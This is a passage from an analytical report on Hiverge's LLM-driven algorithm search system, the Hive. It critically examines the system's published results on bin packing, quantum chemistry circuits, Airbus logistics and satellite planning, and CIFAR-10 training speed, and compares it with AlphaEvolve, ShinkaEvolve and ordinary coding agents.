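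FunSearch found a similar rule for real test problems. It puts an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually chooses a bin that will have more room left. The standard of comparison was **best-fit**, which always puts an item into the fullest open bin it fits in. On the test set with the shortest lists, best-fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule did only slightly better, at 5.30%. On the longest lists in the same collection, best-fit used 4.94% more and FunSearch's rule 2.47% more, even though FunSearch had trained only on lists of the shortest length.

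The gap was much wider on a second kind of data, with item sizes drawn from a distribution that resembles many real scheduling problems. With 100,000 items, best-fit used 3.79% more bins than the minimum, while the rule FunSearch had evolved for this data used 0.03% more. All the data was simulated, and the test items followed the same pattern as the training items. A real warehouse's orders may not keep following the pattern in the training data, and the customer would have to notice when they change.

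### Why the search keeps weaker programs

A search that always tries to improve its best program soon fills up with near-copies of it, and gets stuck if the next good idea needs a different starting point.

In the bin example, the tailored rule combines two ideas, avoiding small gaps and choosing the tightest bin. Choosing the tightest bin alone is best-fit, which needs three bins for 3, 6, 4 and 7. Avoiding small gaps but taking the first bin that qualifies also needs three. Neither idea alone beats first-fit, so a search that kept only improvements would discard both. If the database keeps both and a prompt shows them together, the model might combine them.

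FunSearch used separate populations, called islands, to preserve such alternatives. Each island began with a copy of the customer's program and developed independently, and the two examples in a prompt always came from the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch compared the best program on each island, emptied the worse half of the islands, and restarted each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Good ideas could therefore spread, but only after the islands had had time to develop different ones.

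Within an island, FunSearch grouped programs by their scores on each test, not only by their overall score. First-fit uses 3 bins for the first list above and 1 for the second, while the tailored rule uses 2 for each. Both use 4 bins in total, so they have the same overall score, but each does better on a different list, so FunSearch would put them in different groups.

It then chose a group with probability

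P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the score of group i and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Suppose one group needs 2 bins on average and another needs 3, so their scores are −2 and −3. At T = 1, FunSearch would choose the better group 73% of the time. At T = 0.25, it would do so 98% of the time. The temperature fell as an island gained programs and jumped back up at regular intervals, so the search alternated between trying varied programs and refining the best ones. Within the chosen group, shorter programs had a better chance.

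Novikov and colleagues give less detail about AlphaEvolve. Its database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind. The researchers also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved scores on the one they cared about. They suspect that programs which do well on different measures are built differently, so the model sees more varied examples.

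Trying a variety of rules also carries a risk when there are few tests, because a rule can score well by chance. Consider a rule that avoids small gaps only for items larger than 5. It packs the first list above into two bins and the second into one, the best possible result on both. But nothing about the problem makes 5 a sensible limit, and the rule may do badly on a third list. A search that runs long enough will find rules like this, so only cases held out from the search can show whether a rule works for the customer's business beyond the test files.

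#### How much the population design matters

Novikov and colleagues tested their design by removing parts of it. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. This version did clearly worse on both test problems, which were finding matrix multiplication methods and arranging spheres around a central one.

Gideoni and colleagues got less favourable results when they compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first simply sampled many programs from a language model and kept the best, and it equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second gave the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and it equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

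The two studies may not conflict. The better of the simple methods still gives earlier programs back to the model, which Novikov and colleagues found useful. Gideoni and colleagues question the elaborate selection added to that step. However, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, and it might have more of an advantage with larger budgets or on industrial code bases.

How people stated the problem made a bigger difference. In one inequality problem, the aim was to minimize a number, and every method tested lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482. If this holds for Hiverge's customers, the engineers who help them state their problems may matter more than the search software.

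Much of the work in such a search is also wasted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The final program was usually four to six changes away from the starting program, so most of the 100 attempts in each run contributed nothing to it.

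The most common change was adjusting a number in the program, which needs no language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used 24 tries of an ordinary tuning method to improve their numbers. The tuned programs equalled or beat the run's final result in 13 of the 15 cases compared. None of these runs used the Hive, which may waste less. Still, a customer with an existing algorithm would benefit from tuning its numbers first, because a gain over a badly tuned baseline is little evidence of new ideas.

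### What sets the Hive apart

According to Finger and colleagues, the Hive can change code bases with many files and directories, spread its work over many computers, and use cloud GPUs in its sandboxes. GPUs matter when the test requires a lot of computation. In the Quantinuum project, for example, the evaluator used them to simulate quantum circuits with NVIDIA's software.

Handling many files is no longer rare. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service that accepts programs with many files. Google Cloud recommends at most 50 files and about 4,000 to 5,000 lines in total, and it allows up to 30 candidates in progress at once. Hiverge has published no comparable limits, so outsiders can't tell whether the Hive can handle larger code bases.

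The two products may divide the work differently. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts, but the customer must build and run the evaluator. Hiverge's *Hive-CLI*, a command-line tool for starting searches, runs the evaluator for the customer. It packs the customer's experiment into a self-contained software image and tests candidates in parallel sandboxes on a computer cluster.

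The tool's instructions refer to "your" cluster, which suggests that customers could run searches on machines they control. That would fit what Hiverge told Dina, that customers keep control of their intellectual property. But Hiverge has since archived the tool's public code, so the current product may work differently. The company also offers a small demonstration code base for a first experiment.

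### Exact solvers and neural networks

In his 2025 talk, Fawzi compared the Hive with two older ways to solve such problems. One is an exact solver, which takes a mathematical description of the problem and looks for an answer it can prove is the best. He granted that solvers are mathematically sound and easy to deploy, but said they are "not scalable at all" and fail on problems with millions of variables.

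This is overstated, because solvers handle some problems of that size if the constraints have a convenient structure. A solver that runs out of time can often still return its best plan so far, with a limit on how far that plan is from the optimum. A program from the Hive has no such limit unless somebody proves one. The case for the Hive is stronger when a firm must decide within milliseconds, or when it can simulate its problem but can't write it down as equations. A customer may also be able to use both. Finger and colleagues let the Hive import any software package it needed, so a candidate program could call a solver for part of the work.

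Fawzi objected to neural networks because nobody can see how they reach a decision, they are unsafe to deploy and they need a GPU. The first objection is the strongest, and Google's preference for a readable scheduling rule supports it. The GPU objection is weaker, since small networks run well on ordinary processors. Code also gets harder to read as it gets longer. An engineer can check a scheduling rule of a few lines in minutes, but a 1,600-line planner might take days. Even so, the engineer can test the planner's parts separately and correct a single mistake, which is hard to do in a neural network.

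### Ordinary coding agents

Fawzi also said in the talk that language models "can't plan at all" and that coding agents are not good at finding a business's core algorithms.

The first was about asking a model directly for a plan, such as the full list of movements for a Beluga. In 2025 a model could easily lose track in a plan that long. This is no longer true of current models, which can reason through many steps, run code and check their plans as they go. It was also never a good argument for the Hive over a coding agent, because a coding agent can write a program that does the planning, just as the language model in the Hive does.

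There was already evidence against the second claim when Fawzi made it. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's ALE-Agent came 21st in a live contest against 1,000 human participants in May 2025. The programming site AtCoder runs the contests, and their problems are modelled on logistics and factory scheduling, which is close to what Hiverge sells. Sakana AI says the agent's whole run in a later contest cost about $1,300.

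ALE-Agent differs somewhat from an ordinary coding agent, though, because in the later contest it wrote many programs in parallel and improved them by repeated analysis, much as the Hive does. Its success shows that language models can do this work, but it also partly supports Fawzi's view that they need a search process built around them.

The simple methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested are harder to reconcile with his claim. One of them, which showed the model earlier programs, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then. Google's own AlphaEvolve service changed its default model three times between June and October 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon.

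The remaining difference is mainly in how they organise the work. A coding agent usually follows one line of work and stops when the task seems finished, while the Hive keeps many competing programs and can continue for as long as the customer pays. Dina makes a similar distinction, writing that a coding agent carries out a given task while the Hive looks for new approaches. But a coding agent runs much the same cycle if a user gives it an evaluator, tells it to store every attempt and has it continue for days.

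Better models should help the Hive, as they helped AlphaEvolve. They may also make the search around the model less valuable, because islands and temperatures help less when a model needs ten attempts to find a good algorithm than when it needs a million.

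## What do the Hive's published results show?

Apart from a fast training program for CIFAR-10, an image-recognition test, Hiverge's main published results come from a quantum chemistry study and two projects with Airbus. The chemistry study, which appeared in March 2026, is by far the best documented. Finger and colleagues explain what they compared the Hive's algorithms with, how they tested them and which parts of each algorithm accounted for its performance. The only public information on the Airbus projects is a few sentences from Hiverge and the press and, for one project, the finished code.

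### Finding a molecule's lowest energy

The lowest energy a molecule's electrons can have, called the ground-state energy, helps chemists predict how fast a reaction will run or how tightly two molecules will bind. Chemists usually want to know it to within 1.6 millihartree (thousandths of a hartree, the field's standard unit of energy), a margin called **chemical precision**. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five, so larger errors soon spoil the prediction.

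A quantum computer can look for the ground state by trial and error. It prepares a trial state of the electrons, measures the energy, and tries again with different settings. Suppose a molecule has only two arrangements, A with energy 0 and B with energy 3, in arbitrary units. A quantum state can be a mixture of the two, and an angle θ sets how much of each it contains. If the coupling between the arrangements has strength −2, the energy of the mixture is

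E(θ) = 3 sin²θ − 4 sin θ cos θ.

| Angle θ | Energy |
|---|---|
| 0° (only A) | 0.00 |
| 15° | −0.80 |
| 26.6° | −1.00 |
| 45° | −0.50 |
| 90° (only B) | 3.00 |

B has a higher energy than A, but adding a little of it to A gives a lower energy than either has alone. No angle gives an energy below −1, the true ground-state energy. Likewise, an exactly calculated trial energy for a real molecule can't fall below its true ground-state energy. This makes energy a convenient score for an automated search, because lower is always better.

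A real molecule has many more arrangements, so the circuit needs more operations. Each operation, called an **excitation**, moves one or two electrons partly into empty places, and its angle determines how much. The Hive's task was to write a function that chooses the excitations, puts them in order and sets their angles.

Finger and colleagues measured resource use by the number of **circuit evaluations**, meaning how often the program needs a new energy value, and the number of **two-qubit gates**, the operations that link two qubits and are especially prone to errors. If each gate fails once in 1,000 uses, a circuit with 300 of them runs without a gate error about 74% of the time.

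#### The baselines and the test

The researchers compared the Hive's algorithms with two human-designed methods. ADAPT-VQE, from 2019, adds the excitation that would lower the energy most steeply, then readjusts every angle in the circuit. QEB-ADAPT-VQE, from 2021, shortlists ten excitations, tries each one with a full readjustment, and keeps the best. Both need many evaluations. In the researchers' version, calculating which way to turn each angle takes four evaluations, so doing this once for a circuit with ten angles takes 40. QEB-ADAPT-VQE repeats the full readjustment for all ten candidates.

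The test molecules were lithium hydride, water and fluorine. The Hive searched for a separate algorithm for each, using only a few bond lengths (distances between atoms). The researchers then tested each algorithm on other bond lengths of the same molecule, from near its natural shape to atoms far apart. Stretched bonds are harder because no single arrangement of the electrons dominates, and every method in the study starts from one.

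All three algorithms kept to chemical precision on the held-out bond lengths. The table shows the cost of reaching it at one bond length.

| | Lithium hydride | Water | Fluorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Evaluations, Hive's algorithm | A few hundred | 1,000 to 10,000 | A few hundred |
| Evaluations, baselines | Orders of magnitude more | Typically about 10 times as many for ADAPT-VQE and 100 times for QEB-ADAPT-VQE | More |
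| Hive's circuit | Fewer than 10 excitations | Tens of excitations, a few hundred two-qubit gates | Often only a handful of excitations and tens of gates when stretched |

For lithium hydride and fluorine, the main advantage of the Hive's algorithms was that they needed less computation. For water with stretched bonds, they were also more accurate, because the baselines often stopped with the energy still 1 to 10 millihartree too high. The algorithms reduced the number of evaluations more consistently than the number of gates, which Finger and colleagues describe as comparable to the baselines' or lower.

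The comparison was fair in one important way, because the researchers gave the baselines the same types of excitation that the Hive's algorithm used for each molecule. The differences therefore came from how each method chose and adjusted the excitations. The stopping rule also seems fair to QEB-ADAPT-VQE on water. It stopped only when its best candidate lowered the energy by less than a thousandth of a millihartree, so it was probably stuck. The paper gives no such figure for ADAPT-VQE, which nearly always stopped because its latest improvement was too small. A stricter limit might have let it get closer to the exact energy, but with even more computing resources.

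The age of the baselines is a bigger problem. Finger and colleagues call them state of the art but also cite newer methods for reducing the same use of computing resources. Two were published in 2025: ExcitationSolve, which adjusts excitations one at a time without calculating slopes, and a method by Ramôa and colleagues that reduces the resources ADAPT-VQE needs. Finger and colleagues note that the Hive's strategies resemble both, but they don't test against either. The factors of 10 and 100 are therefore gains over well-known older methods, and the gain over the best available method may be much smaller.

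#### How small the molecules were

An ordinary computer can solve all three molecules exactly, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. The number of qubits makes these problems look harder than they are. The researchers used STO-3G, a very simple standard description of a molecule, which gives fluorine's 18 electrons 20 places to occupy, ten for each direction of spin. Nine electrons have each spin, so one place in each group stays empty and there are only 10 × 10 = 100 possible arrangements.

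The same calculation gives 225 arrangements for lithium hydride and 441 for water. A laptop can therefore find water's exact ground state in a fraction of a second by solving a standard problem for a 441 × 441 matrix. Fluorine needs the most qubits but has the fewest arrangements, which may be why its circuits could become so short. Chemical precision here means matching the exact answer for the simplified description of a molecule, not a measurement of the real molecule.

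Small molecules are a sensible place to start because the researchers could check every result. The Hive's score for water depended on how well a program reached chemical precision, which can be checked only if the exact energy is known. With a molecule too large to solve exactly, the search could still look for lower energies, but nobody could tell whether the best one was within 1.6 millihartree of the exact value. One workaround would be to find an algorithm on small molecules and use it on large ones, but Finger and colleagues tested each algorithm only on the molecule it was developed for and left wider tests for later.

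The researchers also don't expect this family of methods to work for large molecules. As a molecule grows, the energy can become too insensitive to the angles for the program to find which way to turn them, and reaching chemical precision takes an unrealistic number of runs. The researchers chose these methods because they need fewer resources to simulate and run than the main alternative, which requires much better quantum computers. So the study is a good test of whether the Hive can improve difficult scientific software, but it has not yet produced a result that chemists didn't already have.

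#### What made the algorithms better

Because the Hive produces ordinary code, the researchers could study the parts of the three algorithms. They reduced each one to a basic version that goes through the excitations in a fixed order, sets only the newest angle, and keeps each excitation that lowers the energy enough. They then restored five groups of features one after another and measured the effect at three bond lengths. The basic version never reached chemical precision.

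**Scoring** ranks the excitations before the program tries them. It uses rough estimates from an ordinary computer, so the ranking itself needs no circuit evaluations.

**Growth control** changes how large an improvement the program requires as the circuit grows. It can also postpone excitations that nearly repeat earlier ones.

**Optimisation** improves the way the program sets angles while it builds the circuit. For lithium hydride, the program starts from a rough estimate of the angle and spends a fixed, small number of evaluations on improving it. Finger and colleagues compare this step with published methods that use the regular shape of the energy curve. In the two-arrangement example, the curve must have the form

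E(θ) = a + b cos 2θ + c sin 2θ,

so three measurements are enough to find all of it. The energies at 0°, 45° and 90° give a + b = 0, a + c = −0.5 and a − b = 3. The solution is a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = −2, and the lowest point of the curve is a − √(b² + c²) = 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. The program gets the exact minimum without ever trying 26.6°. The curve for a real excitation has a few more terms and needs a few more measurements.

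**Refinement** readjusts all the angles once the program has finished choosing excitations, because angles set early may no longer be the best after later additions.

**Compression** removes excitations that contribute almost nothing. For lithium hydride, it also rounds the remaining angles to a few standard values.

The same group of features had quite different effects on the three molecules:

| Added feature | Lithium hydride | Water | Fluorine |
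|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Precise at the two shorter bond lengths | Almost no effect | First real improvement |
| Growth control | Small gain, sometimes at higher cost | Wider search, still not precise | Steadier search, still not precise |
| Optimisation | Largest cut in evaluations | First large fall in error, at higher cost | Precise at the two longer bond lengths |
| Refinement | Precise at all three | Precise at the two shorter bond lengths | Precise at all three |
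| Compression | Largest cut in gates | Precise at all three | Shorter circuits |

The breakdown supports Fawzi's argument for tailored algorithms, since the step that helped most with lithium hydride barely helped with water. The code for each step also differed between molecules. The water algorithm has special rules for bond lengths between 1.9 and 2.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the fluorine algorithm has its own for 1.95 to 2.15. Choosing new limits for every molecule would be tedious for a chemist, so the task suits an automated search. But such limits also make an algorithm less likely to work on a molecule it was not written for.

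The credit given to each feature depends partly on the order in which the researchers restored them. Refinement, for example, might have produced much of the gain credited to growth control if they had restored it first. They sorted the code into groups by reading it, with help from a language model, and acknowledge that some routines could belong one step earlier or later.

#### How much came from the prompt

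Several of the eight techniques in the sample prompt for water resemble features of the finished algorithms. One is a penalty for excitations that link distant qubits, which the scoring step for lithium hydride applies in a mild form. Another is a quick trial of the five most promising candidates, and the fluorine algorithm begins with a similar trial. The prompt also includes readjusting all the angles when progress stalls, which the fluorine algorithm can do. The prompts for lithium hydride and fluorine may have differed from the sample, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the ideas came from the prompts.

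The largest saving has the clearest link to the instructions. Finger and colleagues told the Hive that evaluations were resource-intensive and that they would reject any approach that used more of them. Their prompts also discouraged the slope calculations that make the baselines need so many evaluations. For water, they suggested ranking candidates on an ordinary computer first and adjusting only the newest angle in most steps. Any method that followed this advice would use far fewer evaluations than ADAPT-VQE, but it wouldn't necessarily be accurate. The Hive deserves credit for finding combinations that were.

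Other features, such as rounding the angles or postponing excitations that nearly repeat earlier ones, weren't among the eight suggestions. The language models seem to have added these during the search, although Finger and colleagues connect most of the ideas in the algorithms to earlier research. The Hive probably contributed by choosing, combining and tuning known techniques for each molecule. This can be valuable to a customer, but it is a smaller achievement than inventing a new kind of quantum algorithm.

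The study can't show how much of this required the Hive. Finger and colleagues don't report a search without the hints, or a comparison with a chemist or an ordinary coding agent given the same prompt.

#### The run on a quantum computer

The evaluation counts came from simulations that returned the exact energy every time. A real quantum computer gives a slightly different result on each run, so its energy figure is an average over thousands of runs, and errors in the machine can shift the average.

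The researchers added realistic errors to a simulation of lithium hydride, then reduced their effect with a correction method that relies on the molecule's known symmetries. The Hive's circuits were then about 6 to 12 millihartree from the exact energy, compared with 13 to 15 for QEB-ADAPT-VQE and at least 100 for ADAPT-VQE. None of the three methods came within the 1.6 millihartree needed.

The researchers then ran the Hive's circuit for one bond length of lithium hydride on Quantinuum's H2-1 quantum computer. The result was 3.1 millihartree from the exact energy, with an uncertainty of 3.4. Finger and colleagues correctly call this statistically consistent with chemical precision (an error within 1.6 millihartree), but it is also consistent with an error of 6 millihartree. If the uncertainty is one standard deviation and follows a bell curve, there is only about a one in four chance that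 the true error is within 1.6 millihartree.

Reducing the uncertainty from 3.4 to 0.8 millihartree would take about 18 times as many runs, because uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of runs. More runs would not reduce a steady error caused by the machine, and the simulation had suggested that this error was several millihartree. The hardware result may therefore have been partly due to luck. The paper reports no hardware runs for the baselines.

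The test was still demanding, because earlier hardware calculations for lithium hydride usually simplified the molecule until it needed only a few qubits, while this one used all 12. However, the machine seems to have run only the finished circuit, with its angles already set in simulation. The run shows that the circuit can tolerate the errors of a real machine, but not that the Hive's algorithm could build such a circuit on one, because every energy value it relied on would be uncertain.

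To estimate how good a quantum computer would have to be, the researchers also simulated one with gate errors 100 times rarer than today's and better memory. The energies from the Hive's circuits were off by only 0.3 to 1.2 millihartree at all three bond lengths tested, while the baselines still missed chemical precision at most of them. The shorter circuits could therefore let a future machine do this calculation sooner, unless someone finds a better method first.

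#### The cost of the search and the people behind the study

Finger and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes a lot of computing because it has to run quantum circuits for every candidate. They don't say how many candidates the Hive tried or how much computing the searches took. A customer would need that figure to know when an algorithm has saved as much computing as the search used. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates at five bond lengths, with 300 evaluations each time, for a total of 1.5 million evaluations. If the resulting algorithm saves 10,000 evaluations per use, it has to be used 150 times to make up for the search. The search would never save computing overall for a molecule that a laptop can solve in less than a second.

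All 13 authors work for Quantinuum or Hiverge, and both companies benefit from a good result. Quantinuum sells the quantum computer and the chemistry software used in the study. Konstantinos Meichanetzidis, who led Quantinuum's side, had already co-written a paper with Alhussein Fawzi and Romera-Paredes on using AlphaTensor to shorten quantum circuits. So Quantinuum's decision to work with Hiverge is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a company with no earlier ties to the founders would be.

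The researchers describe their methods in enough detail for others to find weaknesses in them. They explain when the baselines stopped, give a sample prompt and show which features didn't help. They also published the code skeleton that the Hive started from, so another team could run a different search system on the same task.

### The Beluga challenge

The work on Airbus's Beluga cargo planes is closer to what most businesses would want from Hiverge. Airbus makes aircraft parts at different sites and flies some of them to assembly plants. *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations* (2025), by Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues, describes what happens when the parts arrive.

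Each part travels on a jig, a frame made for that kind of part. Workers unload the jigs and store them in long racks outside until the factory needs them. One end of each rack faces the aircraft side and the other faces the factory. Workers can reach only the jig at either end, so they can't remove one from the middle until they have moved all the jigs on one side of it. Once the factory has taken a part, its empty jig goes back into the racks and waits for a flight to the site it came from. The factory needs the parts in a set order, and each outgoing flight needs certain types of empty jig.

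Suppose parts 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order, and the factory needs part 2 first, then 1, then 3. If workers push all three into one rack from the aircraft side, part 1 ends up nearest the factory and blocks part 2. They then have to move part 1 to another rack, which is called a swap and takes about 30 minutes. Putting part 1 in rack A and parts 2 and 3 in rack B avoids the swap but uses a second rack.

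The empty jigs make the problem harder. After the factory has taken parts 2 and 1, rack A is empty and rack B holds only part 3. If workers push an empty jig into rack B from the factory side, the jig blocks part 3's way to the factory, and part 3 blocks the jig's way to the aircraft. The jig would block nothing in rack A. A simple rule that uses the first rack with enough space, like first-fit for bins, could easily make the wrong choice.

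The fuller the racks are, the more swaps the workers need, and in the worst case the whole system can get stuck. Eifler and colleagues say delays could bring penalties of millions of euros. Experienced engineers make a new plan by hand whenever a flight or the production schedule changes, which can take up to two hours. No known method solves every case of this class of problem both exactly and quickly. Even examples with fewer than ten jigs and five racks can be difficult in practice.

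#### Which part did Hiverge win?

Airbus and TUPLES, a European research project on trustworthy planning software, turned this problem into a public competition. TUPLES Consortium's *The Beluga™ Airbus Competition Challenge* (2025) announced it in February 2025, with a prize budget of €5,000 and a chance for the winners to work with the project. The competition had three parts:

- The deterministic scalability part asked for good plans when everything about the problem is known in advance.
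- The probabilistic scalability part added uncertainty, so a program had to be able to respond to events.
- The explainability part asked for software that could explain a plan to the people using it.

Kahn wrote in Fortune (2025) that Hiverge had won the challenge, and in the Mindstone talk Fawzi claimed first place, but neither said which of the three parts Hiverge had won. It can't have won all three, because WASP, a Swedish research programme, reported in May 2025 that a team from Linköping University had won the explainability part. WASP also described that team as the winners of the whole Beluga challenge, so both sides have presented a win in part of the competition as a win of the whole.

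The organisers don't appear to have published the winners of the two scalability parts, but the deterministic part is more likely to be Hiverge's. Fawzi described a function that takes in a problem and returns a plan, and measured success by the number of movements. A complete plan made in advance suits a problem without surprises. The probabilistic part remains possible because he also called the function a "policy", the usual word for a program that chooses each action as events unfold.

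The strength of the competition is also unclear. WASP names four other members of the Linköping group who entered the challenge but not the explainability part, so Hiverge probably had at least one experienced rival. First place would be good evidence for the Hive if several specialist teams competed, since the organisers wrote the problem and presumably judged the entries. It would be much weaker evidence if only a few teams entered.

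#### What the planner does

Fawzi said that the finished 1,600-line planner solved the problem "perfectly", and showed a list of scenarios for which it had found a plan and the starting program had found none. The starting program was empty, so it was the easiest possible baseline. Fawzi probably meant that the planner solved every scenario, not that each plan had the fewest possible movements. Eifler and colleagues say that none of the algorithms in their own system can find the best plan in a reasonable time, and Fawzi gave no proof that the Hive's planner can.

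Hiverge has made the planner public, so others can compare its plans with those of the TUPLES project's own programs. One of these, which people wrote specifically for the Beluga problem, is a good comparison. It repeatedly picks a useful next goal, such as getting a certain jig to the factory, and then tries moves that are likely to achieve it. It is fast but sometimes fails to find a plan. If the Hive's planner needed fewer swaps or solved more scenarios than this program, that would be better evidence of how well the search works than any comparison with a general-purpose planner.

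#### Faster than what?

Kahn reported that Hiverge's solution was 10,000 times faster than "the existing aircraft-loading algorithm". But Eifler and colleagues describe engineers who planned by hand, so it is unclear which algorithm he meant. According to Quested, the Hive's algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than "existing classical planners", which are probably general-purpose programs that can work on any planning problem written in a standard form.

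What the figure means depends on which of these was the baseline. If it was an engineer who needs two hours, a planner 10,000 times faster would take 0.72 seconds. That would help the engineer a lot, but almost any program that solves the problem would give a similar gain. If the baseline was a general-purpose planner, the gain comes at least partly from knowing the problem in advance, and a hand-written program for the Beluga might be just as fast. Only a comparison with such a program would show what the Hive added.

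The size of the test cases also matters, because planning times can rise steeply with the number of jigs. The same two programs might differ by a factor of 10 on a small case and 10,000 on a large one. Many tests also stop a slow program after a fixed time. If the limit was 30 minutes and the Hive's planner took 0.18 seconds, the reported ratio would be 10,000 even if the other program never found a plan. Neither Kahn nor Quested gives the size of the cases, the computers used or the quality of the plans.

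The measure Fawzi gave for the challenge was the number of movements, not speed, and movements probably matter more to Airbus. Cutting the planning time from ten minutes to a fraction of a second saves less time than avoiding one 30-minute swap. Speed is still useful to engineers who want to compare many plans, for example to see whether they can keep one rack empty or take a trailer out of service for repairs. Each question may need a new plan, and a fast planner lets them answer dozens before the next flight lands.

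There is no public sign that Airbus uses the Hive's planner at its sites. The system that Eifler and colleagues tested with Airbus engineers in Hamburg in May 2025 used the TUPLES project's own planning methods. But WASP reported the competition result that same month, which left little time to add a new planner.

### Planning satellite images

Hiverge's other project with Airbus concerns satellites that photograph the Earth. Customers request images of particular places, which a satellite can photograph only while they are in view. Modern satellites can turn to point at a target, but turning takes time they could spend taking pictures. Barrault, Pralet and colleagues describe the problem for a group of satellites in *Multi-Satellite Observation Tasks Dispatching and Scheduling*. The operator has to choose which requests to fulfil, assign each one to a satellite, and decide the order in which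 each satellite takes its pictures.

The order can greatly change how far the satellite has to turn. Suppose one target lies 30° west of its path and two others lie 20° and 25° east of it. If the satellite photographs the 20° target first, then the western one, then the 25° target, it turns 50° + 55° = 105° between pictures. Starting with the western target, then photographing the 20° and 25° targets, takes only 50° + 5° = 55°. That order works only if the western target comes into view early enough.

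A satellite sometimes doesn't have time to take every image. If the western image is worth 6 points to the operator and the two eastern ones 5 each, a satellite that always takes the most valuable image first will turn west. If it can't then turn back in time, it earns 6 points instead of 10. With hundreds of requests, several satellites and clouds that may spoil a picture, no operator can compare all the possible plans. The work also suits a tailored algorithm, because an operator solves much the same problem every day with the same satellites.

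According to Dina, Hiverge helped Airbus improve its choice of images while keeping satellite movements to a minimum. Neither company appears to have published a figure for the improvement, a description of the algorithm or the name of the method it was meant to replace. A single percentage would not be enough, because a satellite can always move less by taking fewer pictures. A useful result would give the value of the images and the amount of turning for both the old and new methods on the same days.

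The best available evidence is that Airbus and Hiverge are now working on further satellite problems. Airbus has the data to compare the new plans with its old ones, and it would have little reason to continue if the first project had failed. But a large company can afford to continue a promising experiment for a long time, and Hiverge hasn't said whether the new algorithm controls any satellites in orbit.

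## Can general-purpose AI models do the same work?

Hiverge's training program for the image test CIFAR-10 allows the most direct comparison between the Hive and general-purpose AI models. The program is public, and in July 2026 the research group Fulcrum asked three such models to improve it. Two failed. The third, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, made the program faster, though an audit discounted much of the apparent gain.

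### The CIFAR-10 contest

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and ships. A program trains a neural network on 50,000 of them, and the network then classifies the other 10,000. The contest is to reach 94% accuracy in the least time on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

The 94% target comes from DAWNBench, a Stanford University competition. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, described how fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, won the competition's CIFAR-10 sections for fastest and cheapest training. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, noted that people also score roughly 94% on CIFAR-10 images.

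In Jordan's version of the rules, the clock starts when the program first gets access to the training pictures and stops when it has labelled the test pictures. Accuracy must average at least 94% over repeated runs. The official time leaves out some of the waiting a user would notice, because the program may first warm up the chip with dummy data and spend several minutes compiling (translating its code into a form that suits the chip).

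Jordan began with a good conventional program and added one improvement after another:

| Change | Passes through the training pictures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 45 | 18.3 |
| "Whitened" first layer | 21 | 8.0 |
| Later layers start by copying their input | 18 | 6.8 |
| Some settings learn 64 times as fast | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Periodic averaging of the network's weights | 12 | 4.6 |
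| Six views of each test picture | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating mirror images | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compiled code | 9.9 | 3.29 |

The whitened layer helped most. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a raw picture repeats much of its information. This layer converts each 2 × 2 patch into uncorrelated, equally strong signals, so the network doesn't have to learn the conversion.

Training programs often flip pictures at random so that the network learns that a cat facing left is still a cat. With random flips, about half of the pictures face the same way in two successive passes, so the network sees about 75,000 of the 100,000 possible images. Jordan's own idea was to flip each picture on alternate passes, so that the network sees all 100,000 in two passes.

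The next record came from Muon, a new optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights, the numbers it learns. The standard one, Adam, flattens each matrix of weights into a long list, ignoring how the numbers are arranged, as the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) explains. Muon works on the matrix as a whole. If an update would change the weights 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, Muon makes the two about equal, so the network also learns from weaker signals. The optimiser's project page, *Muon*, credits it with lowering the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6, or 2.59 according to Jordan's page, *cifar10-airbench*.

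The contest suits an automated search because each test is short. Accuracy varies slightly from run to run, so small improvements take many runs to confirm. Jordan calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 runs. Jordan's program can complete them all in seven minutes, while a program that took five minutes per run would need 11 hours.

### What the Hive added

Hiverge lists its program at 1.98 seconds, 24% less than Jordan's 2.59. That gain is about as large as Muon's 21%. The listing doesn't show which changes saved the time. The program still has a whitened first layer, a compact network and a Muon-type optimiser, so the Hive improved a design that people had developed over several years.

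Fulcrum later ran Hiverge's program 200 times and got an average of 1.978 seconds. This result is valuable because it comes from outside the company, while the speed claims for the Beluga planner are based on press reports.

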